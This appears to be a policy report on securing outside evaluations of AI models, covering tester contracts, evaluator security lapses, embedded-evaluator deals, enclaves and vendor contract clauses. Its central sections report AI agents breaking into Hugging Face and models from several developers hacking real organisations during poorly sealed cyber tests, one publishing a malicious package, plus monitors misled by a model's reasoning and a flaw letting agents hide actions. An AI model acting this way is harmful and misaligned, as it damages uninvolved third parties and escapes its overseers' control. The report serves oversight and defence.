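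Testers who work on a developer's premises can see secrets that testers given only the weights would not. METR (2026) puts training processes, architecture, release dates and internal incidents in its most sensitive category of data, above the keys to models without safeguards. That ranking suits commercial secrets, because knowledge of a training method, unlike a key, can't be revoked. For public safety, the keys may matter more, because someone who stole a key to a model with strong cyber skills and no safeguards could do serious harm within hours.

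### What the contracts require

OpenAI published excerpts from its testing contracts in November 2025. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement, and one excerpt requires OpenAI's written approval before they publish anything. They must keep secret the unreleased model, its answers, their own results and the terms of the contract, so they need OpenAI's permission to explain how much it may cut from a report.

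Another excerpt has looser terms, which let researchers publish non-commercial results without approval if they come from a version that OpenAI has released to the public. Most secrecy duties also end after two years, except for trade secrets. A tester who found a problem before launch could therefore wait, repeat the test on the public model and publish the result. But the public would learn of the problem only after launch, and would never learn of a problem found only in an internal version. OpenAI calls the excerpts "illustrative", so it is unclear which testers signed which terms.

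The excerpts contain no clause on background checks, the length of a test or when testers must delete their data. OpenAI offers "zero-data retention" where a test needs it. OpenAI then keeps no copy of the tester's prompts or the model's answers, so it cannot train a model on the test questions. It may also lack the records it would need to spot a stolen account.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors regardless of what they find, though some decline. METR takes no payment from developers for such assessments but accepts free use of their models. It can afford to turn down payment because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

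Less is public about the terms for government testers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute. From May 2025, the UK institute ran weekly tests of the safeguards against biological misuse in two OpenAI products, with access to non-public tools, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). The full agreements do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell which officials may use a model, how long the institutes keep the results or who approves publication.

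Some developers do not name their testers. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said that outside organisations had evaluated its model but that it preferred not to identify them. Anonymity may spare a small evaluator some attention from hackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the evaluator is independent.

### How METR guards a model

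METR's own rules cover much of what OpenAI's excerpts leave out. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers working on a model's evaluation can send it prompts or see its answers. Everyone at METR refers to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when two people who know what it is talk privately. New staff have background checks and practise answering awkward questions from a mock interviewer. They learn not to put sensitive names in calendar entries, which may appear on a screen outside a meeting room, and not to bet on prediction markets about things they may know from work.

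METR's researchers log in with physical security keys or similar devices, mostly on approved computers, and software monitors the logs for signs of theft. METR also periodically reviews who still has access, in case someone forgot to remove an account.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, treats every new project as secret until someone makes the case for openness. It does not discuss its security practices in public, so a developer has to ask about them privately.

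METR's precautions did not prevent two near misses in 2026. In March, a METR researcher with no access to sensitive models was running AI agents on a personal server. A flaw in the application, which the researcher had built with AI, turned off the login check without warning. An attacker found the site and asked an agent for its access key. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 of credits on publicly available models.

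METR overlooked the theft partly because its normal work also involves heavy traffic and strange error messages, and partly because the credits were free, so it received no bill. A developer monitoring an evaluator's account would have the same difficulty telling theft from a large experiment. The developer could set a spending limit for each test and have the key expire on the test's last day.

Restricting a model to named testers does little to protect its answers if they are stored in the wrong database. In May a bug in METR's public website exposed a database of unpublished results, which was meant to cover only non-sensitive models but also held some results from sensitive ones by mistake. Hackers were probing METR's systems at the time, possibly to gain access to advanced models. METR took the faulty service offline during the attack, then restored it without noticing the bug. An independent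 researcher reported the bug, and METR found no evidence that the hackers had discovered it.

### When a developer must invite outsiders

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most advanced models to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as running their own tests. Developers may skip the external evaluation if the model is as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. They must give evaluators adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission. Evaluators need suitable security and must agree to protect commercial secrets. The code is voluntary, and wording such as "adequate" lets developers offer less than an evaluator wants.

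Anthropic's policy sets a narrower duty. It requires an independent review of a risk report when a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI policy research centre. GovAI calls the capability threshold very high.

In practice Anthropic has invited reviewers more often than that. For a 2025 review, it gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). In 2026 it gave METR the full text of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR then published an opinion on whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable, which gave readers an independent view of the reasons for hiding text they could not see (METR, 2026).

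METR extended this approach to four companies at once in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the danger that AI agents inside the companies might act against them. METR tested internal models, read their reasoning and wrote a private report for each company. According to METR's announcement, reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies approved which confidential evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control.

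### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the study in unusual detail.

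OpenAI chose the dates to investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with METR on seven questions. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in had spread or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would help. The investigators could ask for data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not analyse the main model's training data or run the model, which OpenAI said it had locked away from its own researchers too. METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to do both, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

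METR was free to describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. For example, OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The two sides tried to agree on wording to describe each cut. METR said on the report's first page that no important cut remained unexplained, except where the report noted one.

The amount of time METR had also affected its findings. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI invited the team back twice and shared more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300.

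METR admits that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to soften its criticism even when no contract forbids it from criticizing the developer.

A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and wanted lawmakers to consider requiring this after severe incidents. Investigators with legal powers would not need an invitation, but more people would come into contact with the developer's secrets.

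OpenAI set stricter terms that summer for a separate test of how well it monitors its own agents. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher for three weeks. OpenAI staff accompanied them and lent them devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had cut from it. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

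### The promise to embed evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, according to Zvi's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that also called for external auditors or evaluators.

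Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic is paying for the evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. The joint business group looks like the kind of business the evaluators objected to in their letter, though it does not by itself make Accenture dependent on Anthropic.

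METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, goes further than any of METR's earlier published terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says that six METR employees can see roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, but not customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Withholding the architecture protects a valuable secret, although evaluators may need it to judge some risks. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the hidden text.

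Anthropic gives other evaluators less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic also plans an intermediate level at which evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more flexible.

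OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi quotes the terms:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Published limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports, with redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) | One training run; the companies have not yet agreed the scope of a broader study of monitoring |
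| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for misbehaviour | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysing models' inner workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Assessors can receive source code, training data and unfinished versions of models where their task requires it, which is far more than query access. But Zvi argues that the agreements do not meet Altman's promise. The projects are short, the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which required less than Altman promised.

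Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what an employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. This restriction guards against rumours and misunderstandings, but it makes a whistleblower's account hard to use unless documents support it.

Employees may also hesitate to talk to external evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees who don't know what the rules allow will probably say less to evaluators, so developers should put in writing what staff may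 share.

### Secrecy and independence

Developers have good reasons to be cautious. They fear that evaluators' staff could take secrets to rivals, and the same few organisations test models for several competitors. A METR employee who moved between projects could learn confidential facts about Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Evaluators also attract hackers, as METR found in May, and a small non-profit has less money for security than the companies whose models it tests.

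However, much of the dispute concerns publication, and a developer can protect its secrets without controlling what evaluators conclude. Escorting evaluators and having them use company laptops reduces theft. Preventing them from disclosing that a redaction exists adds little protection, because knowing that a paragraph is missing doesn't tell a reader what it contained. OpenAI's summer exercise had strict controls on both devices and publication. It could have kept the device controls and dropped the publication controls with little loss of security, provided that the researchers waited until any weakness was fixed before describing it in detail.

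Limits on access are harder to relax safely. An evaluator who can search the developer's systems may find evidence that the developer would not have thought to provide or would have preferred to hold back, but the same freedom would help a spy. The developer can reduce the danger by keeping the team small and logging its searches, but the logs then show the developer what the evaluator is looking for. An independent custodian could hold the logs instead and open them only if someone suspects a leak.

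### Secure rooms

*Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* proposes letting auditors work with model weights in secure reading rooms like those intelligence agencies use. Visitors hand over their phones at the door. The rooms block sound and radio signals, guards protect them, and staff regularly search them for hidden devices.

A room like this protects weights better than it protects research methods, which a visitor can remember. It also makes long experiments awkward, since evaluators need their own software and plenty of computing power. If evaluators bring secret test questions into a room the developer runs, the developer might be able to copy the questions.

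### Accredited evaluators

An accreditation body could check an evaluator's security, staff and finances once, so that developers don't each have to. Accreditation could also make it harder for a developer to turn away a capable critic on security grounds. But developers currently choose their own evaluators, and accreditation would not change that unless a regulator or another neutral body made the appointments.

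A certificate is also weak evidence of daily practice. When the thief took METR's key in March, METR already had a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers the design of security controls on a single date. An accreditor would need to return regularly and test whether the controls work, including on researchers' personal servers.

### Enclaves that keep both sides' secrets

An enclave, the protected part of a computer used in confidential computing, could hide the test from the developer and the weights from the tester. An evaluation might run like this:

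1. The developer and the tester both inspect a small program that will run the test.
2. Each uses attestation to confirm that the enclave is running that program and nothing else.
3. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the tester sends the encrypted questions.
4. The program puts the questions to the model and releases only the scores.

This would work best for a fixed set of questions with clear answers. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is a plausible candidate, because a developer that saw the questions could train its model to pass, and some questions on dangerous biology may be unsafe to share.

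An enclave would help much less with open-ended work. An evaluator looking for deception wants to read whole transcripts, try new prompts and follow up on anything strange. Every transcript that leaves the enclave reveals more about the model, and a model that acts on other computers during a test cannot stay sealed inside the enclave. METR also could not have learned through an enclave how OpenAI's staff monitor their agents.

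The enclave's location also matters. Researchers have extracted secret keys from protected processors with cheap equipment, so a developer that hosts the enclave could in theory use the same method to read the tester's questions, and a tester that hosts it could try to extract the model's weights. Hardware in a third company's building would suit both better, although they would then have to trust that company's technicians.

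## What happened when a shared testing vendor left its environments online?

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests run by the same vendor, Irregular. The models were supposed to attack simulated companies on isolated machines, but the machines were connected to the internet. The earliest known incident happened in January, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic noticed the problem until July. Nobody has accused Irregular's staff of stealing a model or abusing their access. The incidents harmed outside organisations that had not agreed to take part.

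### Who did what

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into another machine and retrieve hidden information, the "flag". Irregular built the scenarios and the machines. Anthropic told its model, Claude, in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, which is safe only if the environment is sealed.

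Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames the open connection on a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and says that neither company knew about it. Neither has explained which of them was supposed to check. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* suggests how the misunderstanding could have happened. Some cyber tests need internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use it, so the right setting can differ between tests. Each company may have assumed that the other had confirmed the setting.

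Anthropic began its review on 23 July, only after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. By the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, involving three organisations and six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the organisations. The two it had reached by its announcement on 30 July had not detected the intrusions.

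### What the models did

In the case with the most serious impact, Irregular had given a fictional target company a name that matched a real website's domain. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, it attacked the real one. It did so in four runs and obtained credentials and access to a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

OpenAI's models attacked a real website in the same way. Irregular told OpenAI about the attack on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) made it public on 4 August. Meta also said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*.

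| Developer and model | How the model reached a real target | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Not published in detail | Broke into third parties' systems |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company shared the fictional target's name | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software registry | 15 systems ran it, and the model entered a security company's database |
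| Anthropic, internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets | Broke into one company's application |
| OpenAI, model not named | A real website shared the fictional target's name | Exploited the site and used credentials to operate it |
| Meta, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1 | Not published in detail | Exploited a flaw in a third-party service and reportedly altered a company's internal environment |

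The models mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, they did not need an unknown software flaw to reach the internet.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but withdrew that judgement in September. Its researchers had shown each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the test itself, the model clearly identified the evidence as real in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task. The open connection made the harm possible, but a human tester would probably have realised that the registry was real and stopped.

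### A fourth incident, from January

Anthropic's July review had relied on an AI agent to find the runs that might have had internet access, and the agent missed some. Anthropic discovered the missed runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident among them. In that incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

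Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The fourth incident also involved Irregular. Anthropic's July post names Irregular as the partner in the first three incidents, and its September report says that the same partner, which it does not name, built all four evaluations.

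This incident moved the start of the problem from April back to January. Anthropic could have found the incident sooner if every run had come with a record of its network settings. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that every evaluation should leave such a "receipt". If a vendor finds a fault months later, its customers can look up which of their results the fault affected.

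### One issue or several?

Irregular says all the disclosures after Anthropic's first one "refer to the same underlying issue" and are "not materially separate incidents". It traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, in which a model helps a malicious employee reach a company's database. Irregular published this account in August, before Anthropic disclosed the January case.

OpenAI's account supports Irregular's, because it describes the same coincidence of names. Meta's is too brief to show whether it does, though Irregular told Reuters that it was the "exact same" issue. Anthropic's account conflicts with Irregular's, because Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario and that only one began with a shared name.

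The two accounts can be partly reconciled. Irregular also says the problems arose in one of its "most sophisticated evaluation sets", and a set can contain several scenarios. The most likely reading is that Irregular left internet access open across a group of tests, and models then caused several separate incidents. If so, changing the fictional company's name would have protected one website but would not have stopped the malicious package.

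Irregular has a commercial reason to count everything as one incident, just as its customers have a reason to stress the vendor's part. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident" (The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*). Irregular has not published a total number of incidents. Woodward also noted that Irregular gives three explanations for the shared name. It blames human oversight, says that the real domain was little known, and warns that new domains can appear after a test is written. Checking names again before each run, as Irregular now proposes, would mainly help with new domains.

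### Why nobody noticed

Security software usually raises an alarm when it detects an attack, but a cyber test consists of attacks. Irregular says that existing tools flag most of what a model is supposed to do in its tests, so a real intrusion is hard to spot among the false alarms. The intrusions were also rare, occurring in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, according to Irregular, and usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's first review found them in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500.

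Time was also short. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release. Spending one minute on each of 5,000 transcripts would take 83 hours. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a single run could take up most of a 48-hour window.

Deadlines do not explain why nobody found the problem in the months after a test ended. Anthropic says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts. The sample size is not public, but a random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six affected runs. A 10% sample would have missed all six more than half the time.

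A monitor could have ignored the attacks and watched where the traffic went. In a sealed environment, any connection to an outside address is a fault, however harmless it looks. Irregular says the harm came late in the run, but such a monitor would have raised the alarm early, because Mythos 5 first reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the malicious package at about its 1,400th.

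Blocking outside traffic would have been better still. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called this a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Testing the block takes some care. Opus 4.7's machine had a direct connection, which someone could have found by trying to open a public website. Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during the exercise, so the same quick check from its starting machine might not have revealed the problem.

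AI monitors that read a model's reasoning can be misled by it. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's repeated, mistaken claim that it was in a simulation. A separate system that checks actions before they run caught this behaviour reliably. Vendors therefore should not rely on a tested model's own account of whether it is in a simulation.

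By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in a July test. According to OpenAI, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions, but the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers within three days and staff contained the activity in about an hour.

### An accident with one vendor and three customers

Irregular's mistake was an accident, so it counts as insider risk only under the broader definitions. As with the missed patch at the FBI, a background check would not have prevented it. Irregular also had security expertise. Under its former name, Pattern Labs, it had worked with Anthropic on ways to protect model weights from cloud administrators.

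The more important weakness was that two companies shared a task and neither checked that the other had done its part. Anthropic could have asked for proof that the machines were offline, and Irregular could have checked what Anthropic was telling the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, but it says its security drive overlooked evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all".

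The damage also fell on organisations that an AI developer's security team isn't focused on protecting. Irregular says it has no evidence that anyone breached a customer's systems or leaked a customer's data. Woodward thinks this is probably true but potentially misleading, because the customers are the AI developers and the victims were other organisations. A developer that considered only what a vendor could do to the developer's own assets would have rated these tests as fairly safe. Anthropic ran them on machines with no access to its sensitive systems, which protected Anthropic but not the companies the tests could reach over the internet.

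Because several developers used Irregular, one error affected them all. A vendor that reuses a test can compare models fairly and spread the cost of building it, but it also repeats any mistake in the test. Models from competing companies therefore attacked the same real website without its owner's consent. Sharing a vendor helped once somebody found the fault. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. With separate vendors, OpenAI might have had to find the problem itself.

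Spreading tests among more vendors would limit how many tests one vendor's mistake could affect, but it would also give more organisations access to unreleased models. A developer could instead keep one main vendor and pay a second firm to inspect its environments. The second firm would need access only to the machines and their network settings, not to the model.

### What has changed since

Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and resumed them by the end of August. It has asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

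- The test environment should have no internet access by default, and its only outside connection should be to the model itself. The vendor should verify this before every evaluation.
- The vendor should have the model look for a way out under close supervision, inside a second sealed environment if possible, before the real test begins.
- The vendor should confirm that the challenge is solvable, because a model that cannot reach its intended target often looks for another.
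- The prompt should say which systems are off limits, and give orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access").
- A monitor should follow the test in real time, alert a person and end any run that goes out of bounds.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that the rule about prompts is the weakest of these. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it of its limits immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. An instruction at the start of a 30-hour run may have even less effect, so the network block matters more than the prompt's wording.

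Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them, according to Semafor's unnamed source. It has also promised more manual review, a team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and clearer records of what it has agreed with customers about each test. Woodward pointed out that these promises have no dates, named owners or measures that outsiders could use to check them. Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec said that monitoring such tests "seems like a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services". Irregular also announced a white paper on running cyber tests safely, but does not appear to have published it.

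OpenAI said in August that it would review how it and outside testers agree on internet access, monitoring and stop conditions. In October three US agencies, including CISA, published ten voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents. The agencies recommend limiting network traffic to approved addresses through a monitored gateway, and assuming that AI agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

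METR is investigating all four Anthropic incidents, initially for eight weeks, under an agreement announced in September. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. METR's November report on Anthropic's research was a separate project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's findings on the incidents do not appear to be public, so the only detailed accounts still come from the companies involved.

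## What can a contract require of a vendor, and what can it not secure?

A developer cannot discipline a vendor's staff, so it writes its security rules into the contract with their employer. The contract can require the vendor to vet its workers, report a breach quickly and pay for some of the damage. Payment can cover the cost of warning customers whose details a vendor has lost, but it cannot undo the copying of model weights. Terms that limit what a vendor receives therefore matter more than terms on compensation.

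### From choosing a vendor to leaving it

NIST's guide *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2024) makes security part of every stage of a purchase. The buyer identifies a need, sets requirements, researches suppliers, and assesses the risk of each bidder and its product. After signing, the buyer checks that the supplier keeps to the contract, according to a passage quoted in Inside Cybersecurity.

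An AI developer can start by ranking vendors by what they can access instead of what they cost. A cheap tool that collects every customer's email address needs more scrutiny than an expensive furniture supplier. The ranking needs updating because a firm hired to translate help pages may later receive customers' conversations.

The developer usually sends the vendor a questionnaire. The answers are only the vendor's own account, so the developer also asks for an audit report from an outside accountant or certifier. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) require a yearly independent audit, such as a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, which covers how well controls worked over several months. An OpenAI job advert describes vendor assessments that move "beyond questionnaires and attestations" and examine configurations and logs. The advert is evidence that OpenAI wants to do such assessments, but not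 of how often it does them.

Google's *Information Protection Addendum* (2024) allows Google to audit its suppliers' protection of personal information once a year. Google may instead accept a recent SOC 2 or ISO 27001 report if an officer of the supplier certifies that nothing important has changed since. Accepting a report saves both companies money, but Google then relies on an auditor that the supplier chose.

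Once work begins, OpenAI's suppliers must review at least every quarter who has access. Those that provide online services must also pay outside testers each year to try to break into their systems. When the contract ends, the supplier must return or delete what it holds.

### The main clauses

| Clause | Sample wording (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Security duties | "Vendor shall open Developer's files only to staff who need them, and shall require two-step login for every account." |
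| Breach notice | "Vendor shall tell Developer within 24 hours of suspecting a breach, even if it does not yet know the cause." |
| Audit rights | "Developer may inspect Vendor's records and premises on ten days' notice, or immediately if it suspects a breach." |
| Subcontractors | "Vendor shall obtain Developer's written approval for each subcontractor and bind it to these same duties." |
| Location and staff | "Vendor shall do the work only in the listed countries and only with the people on the approved list." |
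| Liability cap | "Vendor shall owe no more than one year's fees, except for breaches of confidentiality or security." |
| Deletion at exit | "Vendor shall delete every copy, including backups, within 30 days and certify in writing that it has done so." |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish standard terms that contain most of these clauses, though a large vendor may negotiate different ones. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) sets stricter terms for consulting and support firms. Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) covers companies, and its *Independent Contractor Agreement* (2026) covers self-employed people.

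| Published terms | Breach notice | Who pays | Copies at exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard suppliers | 48 hours | Supplier repays some costs, up to the contract's cap | Delete or return; backups follow the supplier's own schedule |
| OpenAI, professional services | 24 hours | Firm repays some costs, up to the contract's cap | Keep confidential data for seven years unless agreed otherwise; separate rules for customers' data |
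| Anthropic, companies | 48 hours | Contractor, with no cap for breaches of confidentiality or security | Return or destroy; certify on request |
| Anthropic, individuals | "Promptly" | Contractor, up to the fees owed | Return or destroy on request; routine backups may stay |
| Google, suppliers | 72 hours | Larger outsourcing vendors repay direct losses and investigation costs | Return personal data, delete the rest; certify on request |

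The event that triggers a reporting deadline matters as much as the number of hours allowed. OpenAI's deadline covers suspected incidents, so a supplier has to report before it is sure. Google's covers only actual incidents and those the supplier is reasonably certain about. A vendor that investigated a strange login for two weeks before reporting it could meet Google's deadline but miss OpenAI's.

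Some terms also restrict whom a vendor may warn. Under OpenAI's *Supplier Data Processing Addendum* (2023), a supplier needs OpenAI's consent to tell another customer about a breach of OpenAI's data, unless the breach also involves that customer's own information. A vendor that serves several AI developers might therefore need permission to warn those whose information has not yet been breached.

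The same addendum gives suppliers general permission to use subcontractors, but they must give OpenAI 30 days' notice of each new one so that it can object. OpenAI's professional-services firms need written approval instead. Both must bind their subcontractors to similar duties, but OpenAI has no contract with the subcontractors and has to act through the company that hired them.

Professional-services firms must also give OpenAI the names of everyone on a project at least 15 days before it starts. Those people may not do similar work for another AI lab at the same time unless OpenAI agrees. Anthropic bars individual contractors from similar work for other leading developers during the contract and for up to six months afterwards. OpenAI's standard supplier terms contain no such restriction. A restriction like this would be hard on annotation vendors because many serve several developers.

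OpenAI bars suppliers from using staff in heavily sanctioned countries, war zones and places where the US government tells Americans not to travel. These restrictions would not normally exclude China. A separate clause keeps bulk personal data about Americans and government-related data away from "countries of concern", which include China, but it would not cover an annotation guideline, which contains neither kind of data. A developer worried about espionage needs to list in the contract the countries where it will accept staff.

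Google requires a vendor with at least 15 people working from its own site with access to Google's systems to put them in a "clean room", a separate area where phones, cameras, bags and paper are banned. Google can ask for the entry logs and camera footage, which could reveal that managers were not enforcing the phone ban, as allegedly happened at TaskUs.

Workers can also leak a document by pasting it into a rival's chatbot for help. Anthropic forbids contractor companies from sharing its confidential information with other language model providers without consent. OpenAI's *Supplier Code of Conduct* (2026) requires approval for any AI tool that handles OpenAI's data. The code also forbids suppliers to discourage workers, including subcontracted ones, from reporting concerns directly to OpenAI. Annotators who do not know the client's name can make little use of that channel.

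The exit clauses in Anthropic's agreement for individual contractors leave gaps. Contractors may keep confidential information in routine backups, and the agreement sets no date for erasing those backups, but the duty of secrecy expires five years after the contract starts. The published template also requires contractors to follow a vendor code of conduct, but it has a placeholder, "[link to be added]", where the link to the code should be.

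### What OpenAI lost through Mixpanel

In November 2025 a hacker stole customer records from Mixpanel, whose software OpenAI used to track activity on its website for programmers. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the records may have contained names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account numbers. They included no conversations, passwords, access keys or payment details. OpenAI clarified in December that the theft also affected some ChatGPT users who had sent in help requests or logged in to the programmers' site.

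Mixpanel detected the incident on 8 November and traced it to a fraudulent text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025). OpenAI says Mixpanel became aware of the hacker on 9 November. Mixpanel told OpenAI it was investigating, but OpenAI has not published the date of that first notice. OpenAI received the stolen dataset on 25 November and told the public the next day. It then stopped using Mixpanel and promised wider security reviews and stricter requirements for all its vendors.

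OpenAI's standard terms at the time required notice within 48 hours, so notice would have been due by 11 November. Mixpanel's contract is not public, and Mixpanel may have met that deadline. But OpenAI could not warn the right customers until it knew who they were, and it received the affected data only 16 days after Mixpanel became aware of the incident. A deadline for handing over the affected records would have helped more than a faster first notice. OpenAI's 2023 addendum requires suppliers to identify the people affected promptly, but only on request and with no fixed deadline.

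Limiting the data Mixpanel received would have helped most. A website can count its visitors using random ID numbers, without their names or email addresses. A thief who has those details can send convincing messages to programmers who hold API keys for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI warned its customers to expect this. The Coinbase thieves used customer records in much the same way. A developer that ranked vendors only by their access to its models would have placed Mixpanel near the bottom.

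OpenAI has since tightened its published terms, but more for some suppliers than others. In June 2026 it gave professional-services firms a 24-hour deadline, while its October 2026 supplier code still allows other suppliers 48 hours unless their contracts set a shorter limit. The code also makes clear that suppliers must report compromised models and any subcontractor who handles data without authorisation.

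### When the audit report may be false

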